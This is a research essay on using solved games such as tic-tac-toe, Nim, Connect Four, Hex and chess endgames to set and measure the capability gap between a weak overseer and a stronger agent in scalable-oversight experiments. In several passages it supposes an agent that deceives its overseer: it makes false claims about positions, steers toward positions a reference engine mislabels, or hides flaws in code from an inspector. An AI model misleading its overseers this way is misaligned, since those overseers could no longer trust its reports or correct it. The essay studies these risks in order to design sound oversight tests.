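# Game size, branching factor and hidden information as controls for the capability gap between overseer and agent

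## Overseers, agents and capability gaps in games

In AI safety research, an overseer judges, scores or chooses among the outputs of a stronger party, called the agent. The capability gap is the difference between what each can work out or know about the same position or problem, measured on a stated task. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems reliably. To test such a method, a researcher needs a gap of known size that can be made larger or smaller. In games, the researcher can create and adjust this gap by enlarging the board, adding legal moves, capping how far each side looks ahead, or hiding part of the position.

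### Judging work one could not have produced

Suppose a weak chess player has to decide which of two grandmasters has recommended the better move. The same limits that would keep the player from finding that move also make it hard to see what is wrong with the other one. People who supervise AI systems are increasingly in this position. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. It also cites a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues, which defines scalable oversight as the supervision of AI that may be better than its human supervisors at most of what a job requires. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols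 in production. They think the volume of output will overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece of it is too hard for an expert to assess. That problem is separate from the capability gap, and a game experiment with one position and one verdict does not model it.

Real work of this kind has no answer key. If a reviewer approves a program with a subtle flaw and nobody else finds it, the mistake goes unrecorded. There is also no agreed scale for measuring how far the reviewer's ability falls short of the system's.

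The success of an oversight method seems to depend on the size of the capability gap between overseer and agent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate, in which copies of one language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, argued for opposing answers before judges of varying strength. On questions where judge and debaters had the same material, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better answering alone than after reading a debate. GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was probably too weak to benefit and treat the two middle judges as the informative ones. That is plausible, but the four models also differ in training and knowledge, so it is hard to attribute the pattern to the size of the gap alone.

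A game removes some of this uncertainty. Its rules fix which positions are won, lost or drawn, and in a small enough game a computer can work them all out. The experimenter then knows the correct answer, which the overseer does not, and can mark each of the overseer's verdicts right or wrong. The experimenter can also set each side's strength directly, for instance by letting one program look two moves ahead and another look to the end of the game.

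### Tic-tac-toe as a tree

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to illustrate the standard terms using the full game. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, from left to right and top to bottom, and X starts.

The game tree contains every possible sequence of legal moves. Its root is the empty board, each legal move is a branch, and each finished game is a leaf. A ply is one move by one player, so a game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine plies. The branching factor, *b*, is the average number of legal moves in a position. X has nine choices on the first ply, O has eight on the second, and the number falls by one with each ply after that.

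If a typical game has *b* moves per position and lasts *d* plies, its tree has very roughly b^d leaves. Heule and Rothkrantz, in *Solving games*, use this estimate for Othello, with 10 moves per position and 58 turns, and get 10^58. For chess, Fleck's lecture notes *Games 1* assume 35 moves per position and 100 plies, and get about 10^154. Such estimates are very sensitive to the assumed game length. With 80 plies instead of 100, the chess tree would be about 10^31 times smaller.

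Tic-tac-toe allows a check on the formula. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) estimates the size of the game's tree as 9 × 8 × 7 and so on down to 1, which is 362,880. The exact number of games is 255,168, since many end before the board is full. With *b* = 4 and *d* = 9, the formula gives 262,144, which is close to the exact count. But setting *b* to 5, the ordinary average of the numbers from nine to one, gives 5^9, or almost two million. The ordinary average overstates the tree's size because the number of available moves is multiplied at each turn, so *b* should be the geometric mean, about 4.1 here.

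The state space is the set of distinct positions that can arise, and it is much smaller than the game tree. Allis counts it for tic-tac-toe in stages. Each of the nine squares holds an X, an O or nothing, which gives 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. Keeping only those with as many Xs as Os, or one more X, leaves 6,046. Removing positions where play continued after a line was complete leaves 5,478.

The tree is larger than the state space because it counts every route to the same position separately. A drawn final board holds five crosses and four noughts with no line. The players could have filled it in 5! × 4! = 2,880 orders, so this position appears as 2,880 leaves. A program that searches afresh at every turn has to work through the tree, while one that stores a result for each position needs only enough memory for the state space.

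The game-theoretic value of a position is its result when both sides play perfectly. A computer finds it by working backwards from the final positions, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can reach. The value of the empty tic-tac-toe board is a draw. A game counts as solved, at least from its start, once someone has computed the value of its starting position.

Values can be far from obvious even here. Suppose X opens in the corner, on square 1. A reply in the centre keeps the game a draw, and every other reply loses. If O takes square 2, for example, X plays 7, threatening to complete the left column, and O must block on 4. X then plays 9, which threatens both 5 and 8, and O can stop only one of them. The position's value was therefore already "win for X" when there were only two marks on the board.

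All of this assumes perfect information, which Allis defines as every player having access, at any time, to everything that determines the state of the game and its possible continuations. A game has hidden information if some of its state is concealed from a player. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the players cannot see each other's marks. When O makes a first move, X's cross could be on any of the nine squares, and O cannot tell those nine positions apart. The nine positions form an information set, which *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) defines as the set of states that share the same private information for the player to move. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, every information set contains exactly one position.

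Phantom tic-tac-toe uses the same nine squares as the ordinary game but hides each player's marks from the other. It has about 10^10 histories, or sequences of play, by the count in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012). O's best reply depends on X's opening move, which O cannot see. The centre is the right reply to a corner opening but is already taken after a centre opening. Good play may therefore require a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. Good play also no longer leads to a draw. In the simulations of *Multiple Tree for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2011), the first player's chance of winning exceeded the second player's by about 0.81 once both played well.

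### Elo ratings

Researchers usually put playing strength on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If the agent's rating exceeds the overseer's by *D* points, the agent's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings make *D* zero and give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 91%, and leaves the weaker side 9%.

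An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so an agent that scores 91% might win 91 games in 100 and lose nine, or win 82 and draw 18. The distinction matters in games that often end in draws, such as tic-tac-toe. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes its scale as arbitrary. It also notes that a score of 0% or 100% corresponds to no determinate rating difference, though its tables print 800 by convention. If an agent wins every game, it is stronger than the overseer, but we cannot determine by how much from those games.

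Problems also arise at the top of the scale, where performance saturates: play is already perfect, so more capability no longer improves results. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that two superintelligent players of tic-tac-toe would always tie. An overseer that has memorised the game's 5,478 positions will match any agent at tic-tac-toe, however far apart the two are at everything else.

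### Three sources of a gap

A rating gap measures the size of the agent's advantage but not its source. The agent may search further, have learned better judgement, or see more of the position.

In the earlier game where O answered the corner opening on square 2, X's forced win takes five more plies. A program that searches five plies ahead finds the win, but one that searches only four does not and, without another way to judge the position, has no reason to prefer either side.

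Knowledge can also replace search. The board has eight lines, and a player might learn to prefer the move that leaves the opponent the fewest lines to complete. After X opens in a corner, an edge reply leaves X six lines, a corner reply five and a centre reply four. The rule therefore picks the centre, the only move that holds the draw, without looking beyond the move itself. Most game programs combine search and knowledge by looking *k* moves ahead and then estimating how good the resulting position is, as lecture notes from UMass, the University of Massachusetts, describe.

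The size of a game's tree can be irrelevant if a short rule is enough to win. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs for a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and the player who reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 wins without searching the tree. The ratings levelled off once models had found this strategy.

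An information gap differs from both. Suppose an overseer in tic-tac-toe knows that X opened in the corner and that O has replied, but can't see where O played. The overseer can search all eight possible positions to the end and find that one is a draw and seven are losses for O, but it can't tell which one is on the board until it sees O's mark. Kenton and colleagues found something similar with text. In their reading tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and every judge did best when given the article. Debate also beat unaided answering most clearly in those tasks, while results were mixed in tasks where both sides had the same material. Success across an information gap is therefore weak evidence of success across the other two.

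| Source of the gap | Settings that act on it |
|---|---|
| Search | Plies, positions or time allowed to each side; board size, vocabulary, branching factor and game length, which determine how much of the tree a given allowance covers |
| Knowledge | Amount of training; quality of the position estimate; choice of a stronger or weaker model |
| Information | Which marks, cards or past moves the overseer sees |

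The size settings control the capability gap only indirectly, because they make the game harder for both sides. In a game with *b* moves per position, a player who can examine *N* positions searches about log *N* / log *b* plies deep. If the agent can examine a million positions and the overseer a thousand, then with ten moves per position the agent reaches six plies and the overseer three. With a hundred moves per position, they reach three and one and a half. The agent's lead shrinks from three plies to one and a half, even though it still examines a thousand times as many positions. Whether the larger game widens the gap in results depends on how many plies deep the decisive lines are.

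Changing one setting can affect more than one source of the capability gap. Hiding a mark on the board gives the overseer more possible positions to search, and a rule learned on a small board may fail on a larger one.

### Playing well and judging well

Skill at playing a game is an unreliable guide to skill at judging it, which is the overseer's job. The line-counting player, for example, answers the corner opening correctly but misjudges the position after O replies in the opposite corner, on square 9. Each side then has five lines left, so the count comes out level, although the position is lost for O. A player choosing a move only has to rank the best option first, but an overseer judging someone else's move needs the right value for the resulting position, which a good player might never enter.

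Conversely, an overseer can confirm a win that it could not find. An overseer that looks only two plies ahead cannot find X's win after O's reply on square 2. If the agent shows it the winning line, though, it needs to look only two plies past each of X's moves. After X moves to 7, it checks that X can complete the column if O plays anywhere but 4. After X moves to 9, it checks that every reply leaves X a winning square. Together, these checks confirm a win five plies away. Debate and related methods depend on this difference between finding an argument and checking one.

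An overseer can still make mistakes when checking a claim. Suppose the agent claims, falsely, that the centre reply loses too. It shows X taking 9, O answering on 3, and X blocking on 7 with a double threat. Each move is legal and the double threat is real, but O did not have to play 3, and a reply on any edge square would have held the draw. An overseer that examines only the final position will accept the claim, while one that checks at each step whether O had an alternative has grounds to reject it, even if both are equally poor players.

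Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. Engels and colleagues give every model two ratings, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight, and compare both with the model's rating on a public chatbot leaderboard, a rough proxy for general ability. In debates over a set of trick questions, stronger models were better judges but not more successful debaters. In a game about hiding flaws in computer code, general ability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the model inspecting the code. Kenton and colleagues also score the two roles separately, using accuracy against the correct answers for judges and Elo for debaters, and they found that stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy only slightly. Setting a 400-point gap in playing strength therefore does not fix the overseer's error rate, which has to be measured by checking the overseer's verdicts against the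 ground truth.

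## Choosing a game whose correct answers are known

To grade an overseer's verdicts, an experimenter needs a solved game. For some solved games we know only the result of perfect play from the opening position, while for others we know the value of every position that can arise, including those reached only when both players play badly. Oversight experiments produce many such positions, since the overseer makes mistakes and the agent may play or argue badly on purpose.

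### Grades of solution

An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the starting position but not necessarily a way to achieve it. The usual example is Hex, in which two players place stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible, so one player must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is a contradiction, so the first player must have a winning strategy on a board of any size. The proof doesn't identify a winning move, so an experimenter could use it to grade the claim "the first player wins" but very little else.

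A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the starting value against any replies. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) found one for standard 8×8 Othello, which is a draw with perfect play. The resulting program never loses, but Takizawa does not guarantee that it will exploit an opponent's blunder. A strategy that secures the draw still counts as a weak solution even if it misses a win. If the experimenter used such a strategy as the answer key, an overseer would be marked wrong for spotting the missed win.

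A strong solution gives the value and the best play in every position that legal moves can reach, and it takes far more computation than a weak one. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, compares the two for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns of six cells and try to line up four. The search for a weak solution visits about 96 million positions, while a strong solution has to cover 4.53 trillion. The smaller figure is a best case, because Takizawa used an existing strong solution to make the search try the best moves first.

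Takizawa also defines a semi-strong solution, which lies between the two. It gives the exact value of every position that can arise when either player follows a fixed optimal policy and the other plays anything. For Connect Four, this means storing about 342 million positions. A semi-strong solution would be enough for an experiment in which the overseer, with or without advice, plays against an opponent that follows the fixed policy. It is not enough if both sides make mistakes, or if an agent makes claims about moves that such an opponent would never choose. Arguments about a position contain many such claims, so most oversight experiments need a strong solution.

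A strong solution can be a program that computes the best move when needed, rather than a stored table. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) presents a solver for a small two-player game with 15,765,750 possible starting deals. The solver finds the best move in around 0.4 milliseconds, so an experimenter can label positions as they come up. The same approach works for the end of a larger game. Nobody has computed the value of every Othello position, but a program can search every line to the end once few enough squares are empty.

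### Working backwards from finished games

Backward induction, the method of valuing positions from the end of the game, follows three rules for the player to move:

- The position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position.
- It is a draw if no move does that but at least one leads to a draw.
- It is a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position.

Every move in Connect Four adds a disc, so no position can occur twice in a game and the positions fall into layers by number of discs. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) worked forward from the empty board to find every position in each layer, then worked backwards one layer at a time to determine each position's result. The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory. Böck made this feasible by encoding whole sets of positions as compressed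 decision diagrams instead of listing them one by one. The finished table takes up 89.6 GB and gives only win, draw or loss, so Böck added a search for the fastest win or the slowest defeat.

Chess pieces can move back to where they came from, so chess positions cannot be sorted into layers by ply. Endgame tables, which hold the value of every position with a given set of pieces, therefore depend on retrograde analysis, a form of backward induction that begins at checkmate. Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on b7, and Black has only a king on b8. Black is checkmated, so the program records a loss for Black in zero plies. It then takes back White's last move. If the queen came from h7, the earlier position is a win for White in one ply. With the queen on h7 and the black king on d8, White also wins in one ply, because the queen can give mate on d7.

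If the black king is on c8 with Black to move, it can go only to b8 or d8. The program has already recorded both resulting positions as wins for White, so this one is a loss for Black in two plies. Moving White's king back from c6 to c5 gives a win in three plies. The program continues until it finds no new wins or losses, and every position still without a label is a draw.

A capture or promotion takes the game from one table to another, so a program building an eight-piece table first needs the seven-piece tables and the tables for every piece a pawn might become. *Op1* (2026), an article from the free chess site Lichess, gives the example of rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, which depends on 175 eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that number to eight but give some positions the wrong value.

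Mistakes like this would later look like mistakes by the overseer, so the table needs checking. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) built tables for two chess endgames from scratch. Before relying on them, he checked them against two outside sources, an independent count of the positions and the longest forced mate, which Thomas Ströhlein had established in 1970.

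### Counting to 21 and Nim worked in full

In the counting game that Engels and colleagues used, a position is the current total. A player facing 21 has lost, because the opponent has just reached it. From 17, 18, 19 or 20, the player to move can reach 21 and win. From 16, every step of one to four lands on one of those four totals, so 16 is a loss. From 12, 13, 14 or 15, the player can move to 16 and win, so 11 is a loss. By the same reasoning, 6 and 1 are also losses.

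The first player therefore wins by saying 1 and then answering each step of *k* with a step of 5 − *k*, which takes the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. If players may not go past 21, the game can run in 547,337 different ways, but there are only 22 totals to label.

Nim needs a slightly longer argument. Players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The solution, which Charles Bouton published in 1901, uses the binary form of the heap sizes. For heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 it looks like this:

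| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 4 |

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes the nim-sum as binary addition without carrying. Each digit of the sum is 0 if its column has an even number of 1s and 1 if the number is odd. Here every column has an even number of 1s, so the heaps' nim-sum is zero.

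A player who faces a nim-sum of zero loses against correct play. Any move changes exactly one heap, so it changes at least one binary digit and leaves at least one column odd. The opponent can always make every column even again by finding the leftmost odd column, picking a heap with a 1 in it, and flipping that heap's digit in every odd column. Because the leftmost change turns a 1 into a 0, the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

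Suppose the first player takes four counters from the heap of 7, leaving 1, 3, 5 and 3. Only the fours column is odd, and its single 1 is in the heap of 5. The second player's only winning move is to take four from that heap, leaving 1, 3, 1 and 3, and then copy every move in the matching heap. If the first player instead removes the heap of 1, only the ones column is odd, and the second player can win by taking one counter from any of the three remaining heaps. The number of correct moves therefore varies between positions.

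This version of Nim has 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 positions. In 48 of them, including the starting position, the player to move loses if the opponent plays perfectly.

### Candidate games

Connect Four is the largest complete board game in the table below with a published value for every position. Not all of the other results provide labels for arbitrary positions. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) establishes values for the starting positions of Go boards of up to 30 points, usually by proving that Black wins if White receives half a point less than the claimed margin and that White wins with half a point more. An experiment on such a board would still have to solve every other position as it arose, which may take much longer than a table lookup. The paper's solver needs 16 minutes for the empty 5×5 board.

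*HEX and Neurodynamic Programming* (2020) reports values for all 49 opening moves in Hex on the 7×7 board, and *Expected Work Search* (2024) reports that 63 days of parallel computation solved the game on 10×10. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece tablebases for chess, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Lichess has since added eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These are 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in practice.

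| Game | Size | Grade of solution | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 positions | Strong: draw | Solvable by hand | Allis |
| Nim, heaps 1, 3, 5, 7 | 384 positions | Strong, by formula: first player loses | 1901 | Garrido Merchán |
| Connect Four, 7×6 | 4.53 trillion positions | Strong: first player wins | 1988 from the start; 2025 full table | Böck |
| Checkers | About 5 × 10^20 positions | Weak: draw | 2007 | Takizawa |
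| Othello, 6×6 | More than 4.4 trillion positions | Semi-strong | 2024 | Takizawa |
| Othello, 8×8 | About 10^28 positions | Weak: draw | 2023 | Takizawa |
| Hex, 7×7 | 49 cells | Value of every opening move | 2003 | *HEX and Neurodynamic Programming* |
| Hex, 10×10 | 100 cells | From the start: first player wins | By 2024 | *Expected Work Search* |
| Go, boards up to 30 points | At most 3^30, or 2 × 10^14, arrangements | Value of the start, with proof | 2026 | Kharma and Schintke |
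| Chess, seven pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 positions | Strong for these endings | 2018 | Lichess |
| Chess, eight pieces with facing pawns | 5.0 × 10^14 positions | Strong for these endings | 2026 | Lichess |

Writers can easily overstate how fully a game has been solved. Garrido Merchán calls checkers "completely solved" and cites a database of 39 trillion positions, but the database covers only a tiny fraction of the game's positions.

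The correct answers also depend on the exact rules. Under the simpler repetition rules that earlier solvers used, Black wins 4×7 Go by 28 points, the whole board. Kharma and Schintke found that the margin falls to 12 under positional superko, which forbids recreating any earlier arrangement of the whole board. Under superko, identical boards can also have different values, because the legal moves depend on the game's history. If the overseer sees only the current board, the experimenter has introduced an information gap, perhaps unintentionally.

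### From values to labels

Let *v*(*s*) be the value of position *s* to the player about to move, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If a move leads to position *s′*, where the opponent is to move, it is optimal when

−*v*(*s′*) = *v*(*s*)

The minus sign is needed because the opponent's win is the player's loss. Garrido Merchán applies this test to every position in a game. In the tic-tac-toe example where O answers a corner opening on square 2, the position was worth 0 to O before the reply. Afterwards it is worth +1 to X, and therefore −1 to O, so the move is an error.

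Claims can be labelled in much the same way, since "this position is won" describes one value and "this move is better than that one" compares two. An argument of several moves can be checked move by move. In the agent's false claim about the centre reply, exact values show that the mistake is O's move to square 3.

Each piece of advice needs two scores, one for whether the overseer judged it correctly and one for the move the overseer then played. The two scores can differ because an overseer that wrongly rejects a good recommendation may still choose an equally good move.

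When the task is to choose or judge a move, the test has to leave out positions where every legal move is optimal, because nobody can get them wrong. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) excludes these positions, counting a move as optimal if a perfect player could have chosen it. The empty tic-tac-toe board is one of them because all nine openings draw with perfect play, and so is the start of 1-3-5-7 Nim, where all 16 moves lose. If such positions made up 40% of a test, an overseer that guessed correctly on a quarter of the remaining items would score 55% overall.

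These positions can stay in a test of claims about value, since "the player to move is losing" is still true or false. But in 1-3-5-7 Nim, an overseer that calls every position a win for the player to move is right 87.5% of the time, so a fair test would use equal numbers of true and false claims, spread across both won and lost positions.

Right-or-wrong labels treat all errors alike, and there are several ways to grade them by size:

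- **Change in result.** Turning a win into a draw costs one step on the scale above, and turning it into a loss costs two.
- **Change in score.** Othello and Go have winning margins, so an error can cost a number of discs or points.
- **Change in distance.** Endgame tables often record how many moves a win takes, so a move that keeps the win but delays it can count as a smaller error.
- **Depth of the refutation.** An error that loses in two plies is easier to catch than one that loses in twenty.

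I expect the last of these to matter most for oversight, since it is closest to what a weak overseer might fail to see. It is also independent of the others, because a catastrophic move may be refuted immediately.

The experimenter should choose how to score moves before collecting data. Takizawa points out that scoring Othello by margin instead of by result makes it a different game, with possibly different optimal moves. If a player could win by ten discs, a move that wins by two is perfect when scored by result but an eight-disc error when scored by margin. Distance to a win can also be measured in more than one way. Lichess measures its eight-piece endings by the number of moves to checkmate or to a winning capture or promotion, so the recommended move may not be the quickest route to mate. Some of these wins are also too slow for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw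 after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

### When a solved game is too easy

The games that are easiest to solve may leave no room for a capability gap. The counting game has a short rule that gives perfect play, and so does Nim, though Nim's rule is harder to discover. Rada and Lisý found that the strongest language models they tested already played Nim optimally. Nim also lacks intermediate levels of understanding, which makes it hard to create a moderate gap in knowledge. Zhou and Riis explain that covering even a small part of the board can leave no correlation between what remains visible and the correct evaluation. An overseer that doesn't know the rule may do no better than guess.

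The number of positions is only a rough guide to difficulty. Garrido Merchán had a language model write game-playing neural networks, setting every weight from the rules without training. The networks played two chess endgames, both small enough for complete tables, without using search. When they needed to find a tactic one ply deep, they succeeded 84.9% and 100% of the time. In full games, which require a plan over many moves, they succeeded only 0.57% and 9.13% of the time.

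The same experiment roughly measures how much of each solution short rules can capture. After applying its hand-written rules, the construction had to store exceptions for 7.2 of every 1,000 positions on a reduced Connect Four board, 17.7 in tic-tac-toe, 47.3 on a reduced Othello board, and every position in the chess endgames. These figures depend heavily on which rules the networks could express. For example, Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim, needed 890 exceptions per 1,000 even though it has a known formula. Still, the endgame result suggests that a game can have a complete answer key that an overseer could not easily memorise.

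Connect Four and chess endings therefore look like the best starting points. Both have exact values for far more positions than a player could memorize, and both often require long plans. With chess endings, the experimenter can also select positions by how long the win takes.

### Engines as approximate answer keys

The alternative is to use an unsolved game and treat a much stronger program as the reference. This allows full games of chess or Go, with far richer positions than those in any endgame table. But the reference will sometimes be wrong, and its errors affect the results in ways that are hard to see.

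Suppose the reference gives the wrong answer to a share *e* of yes-or-no questions, and these errors have nothing to do with the overseer's. An overseer with true accuracy *a* will then have a measured accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With *e* at 5%, an overseer that is right 90% of the time appears to score 86%, and one that is right 60% of the time appears to score 59%. Random errors like these shrink the measured difference between good and bad oversight, here from 30 points to 27, but an experimenter who knows *e* can correct for them.

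Errors that the agent and the reference share are worse. If the two are copies of one engine and the overseer accepts everything the agent claims, the overseer's measured accuracy is 100% even if 5% of its verdicts are false. A better overseer that catches one of those errors would get a lower score. Letting the agent choose the position adds to the problem. If the reference misjudges 1% of positions at random and the agent can choose among 50, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them is mislabeled.

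There is evidence that engines have such weaknesses. Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs, which learn by playing against themselves, and found that on larger Nim boards the network's evaluations were no better than random guesses. They also found chess positions in which Leela Chess Zero, an engine of the same type, had trouble finding the winning move. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a 5×5 version of chess is a draw and identifies positions that the engine Stockfish misjudged.

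Takizawa had a related problem with Edax, the engine used to solve 8×8 Othello. Some positions that Edax rated as clearly decided took a great deal of computing to prove. Takizawa suspects systematic errors in its evaluations, especially in positions unlikely to arise in real games, and concludes that no threshold of estimated advantage can replace a proof. An agent that is trying to mislead its overseer may steer towards these unusual positions. Keeping only positions where Edax estimates a large advantage would not fully solve the problem, and it would also discard the close decisions that are most likely to separate a weak overseer from a strong agent.

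An engine's playing strength is weak evidence of how accurate its individual labels are. *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a discussion on a computer-chess forum, includes a 50,000-game match between Stockfish with six-piece endgame tables and Stockfish without them. The version without tables scored 49.82%, a difference of about one Elo point, which is within the margin of error. Exact endgame knowledge hardly changed the game results, but the score doesn't show how often the two versions disagreed about particular positions.

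Sometimes an approximate reference isn't necessary. Rada and Lisý judged Connect Four players by their results against an imperfect search program because they thought the game was too large to compute exact move labels easily. Böck's table would have supplied those labels. The program MoHex plays perfectly on Hex boards up to 9×9, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used it as the standard for perfect play.

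Where an engine is the only option, the experimenter can estimate its error rate on positions with known values. For chess, the experimenter could run the engine on seven-piece endings with the same time limit as in the experiment and count how often it disagrees with the tables. The sample should include positions the agent has chosen, since a random sample would miss the effect of selection. Even then, the error rate on seven-piece endings may not hold for positions with thirty pieces.

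## Setting board size, branching factor and vocabulary

A larger board makes a game harder for both overseer and agent, so it can widen the gap between them, leave it unchanged or close it. The effect depends on how close each side already is to perfect or random play. The most detailed measurements come from Hex, whose rules work on a board of any size.

### Hex from 3×3 to 9×9

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In an AlphaZero agent, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses this output to choose a better move. The network then trains on the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes later searches stronger. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other, with 1,024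 games for each pair.

Ratings from separate boards normally can't be compared. Jones put them on a common scale by setting perfect play to zero on every board, with MoHex as the reference. A rating of −400 therefore means an expected score of 9% against perfect play, whether the board is 5×5 or 9×9.

For each board, Jones took the best rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training compute, and fitted one formula to all the boards together:

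Elo = 510 log₁₀ *C* − 430*n* − 4,400

Here *C* is the training compute in arithmetic operations and *n* is the number of cells along one side. The result is limited to between 570 − 270*n*, which is roughly random play, and 0, which is perfect play.

Multiplying an agent's compute by ten adds about 500 Elo. At this rate, an agent with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of about 71%, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. Each extra row on the board lowers an agent's rating by 430 Elo at the same compute, so perfect play takes about seven times as much compute for each row added. The experiments still need little compute. An agent learned to play almost perfectly on a 9×9 board in under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

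The lower limit is less certain. Jones's text says the distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo per row, but the fitted table gives 270. The text also says that the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold per row and the compute needed to improve on random play rises fourfold, which would mean the distance grows by a factor of 7/4 in compute, or only about 120 Elo. An appendix puts the full distance on 9×9 at about 2,000 Elo, close to the table's 1,860, so the table seems the best guide. A bug in the study's search code probably affected the exact numbers too.

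### One overseer and one agent on different boards

Suppose the overseer has 10^13 operations of training compute and the agent has 10^15, and both train from scratch on each board. The formula gives the overseer 6,630 − 3,010 − 4,400 = −780 on 7×7. The agent's result is +240, which the ceiling reduces to 0. The gap is 780 Elo, so the overseer would win about one game in 90.

| Board | Overseer | Agent | Gap in Elo |
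|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6×6 | −350 | 0 | 350 |
| 7×7 | −780 | 0 | 780 |
| 8×8 | −1,210 | −190 | 1,020 |
| 9×9 | −1,640 | −620 | 1,020 |
| 11×11 | −2,400 | −1,480 | 920 |
| 14×14 | −3,210 | −2,770 | 440 |
| 17×17 | −4,020 | −4,020 | 0 |

From 5×5 to 8×8 the gap grows because the overseer gets further from perfect play while the agent stays at or near it. Between 8×8 and 10×10 both lose 430 Elo per added row, so the gap stays at 1,020 Elo, the difference produced by a hundredfold difference in compute. From 11×11 the overseer plays at random. Random play loses only 270 Elo per row while the agent still loses 430, so the gap shrinks by 160 Elo per row until neither side has learned anything.

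The last three rows of the table go beyond the boards that Jones tested, and the size at which the gap disappears depends on the uncertain lower limit. But the gap must shrink eventually, because on a large enough board neither side will have enough training to play better than randomly. The flat stretch is less certain because it follows from the formula's single slope for all boards. That slope is a modelling choice, although fits to the smaller boards did predict the larger ones well. The formula also describes the best agent at each level of compute, and an individual training run can fall well short of that.

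Moving from a 6×6 to a 7×7 board widens the capability gap between overseer and agent while the agent still plays perfectly, so an overseer that rejects an honest recommendation is nearly always wrong. Moving from 8×8 to 9×9 doesn't change the gap but makes the agent less reliable, so some of the overseer's objections will be justified. An experimenter who compared only 6×6 with 9×9 would change both the gap and the agent's error rate at once.

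Experimenters can also set the gap without changing the board by varying how much each player searches during play. On 9×9 boards, Jones found that an agent with ten times more training compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a search of a single position. At that rate, cutting an agent's search from 64 positions to one lowers its rating as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of about 34. An experimenter could therefore train one network and use it for both overseer and agent, with different amounts of search. The two would then share any systematic errors in the network, which may make the agent's mistakes unusually hard for the overseer to catch.

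### The same compute ratio in other games

If the flat stretch in Hex is typical, the number of legal moves should have little effect on the capability gap when both sides are between random and perfect play. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) provides a partial test. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which a player places a piece on a 6×6 board and then rotates one quadrant, aiming for five in a line. Connect Four has at most 7 legal moves and its games averaged 25.4 plies, while Pentago has up to 288 and its games averaged 16.8.

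The two games gave almost the same result. If the agent has *r* times the overseer's training compute, its expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + *r*^(−0.55))

in both. That amounts to about 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. The effect of network size was also nearly identical, at about 350 Elo for ten times more parameters, provided that every network trained until it stopped improving. Pentago's 40-fold larger choice of opening moves did not make a given advantage in compute worth more. Its games were shorter, however, so the effects of branching and length may have cancelled out.

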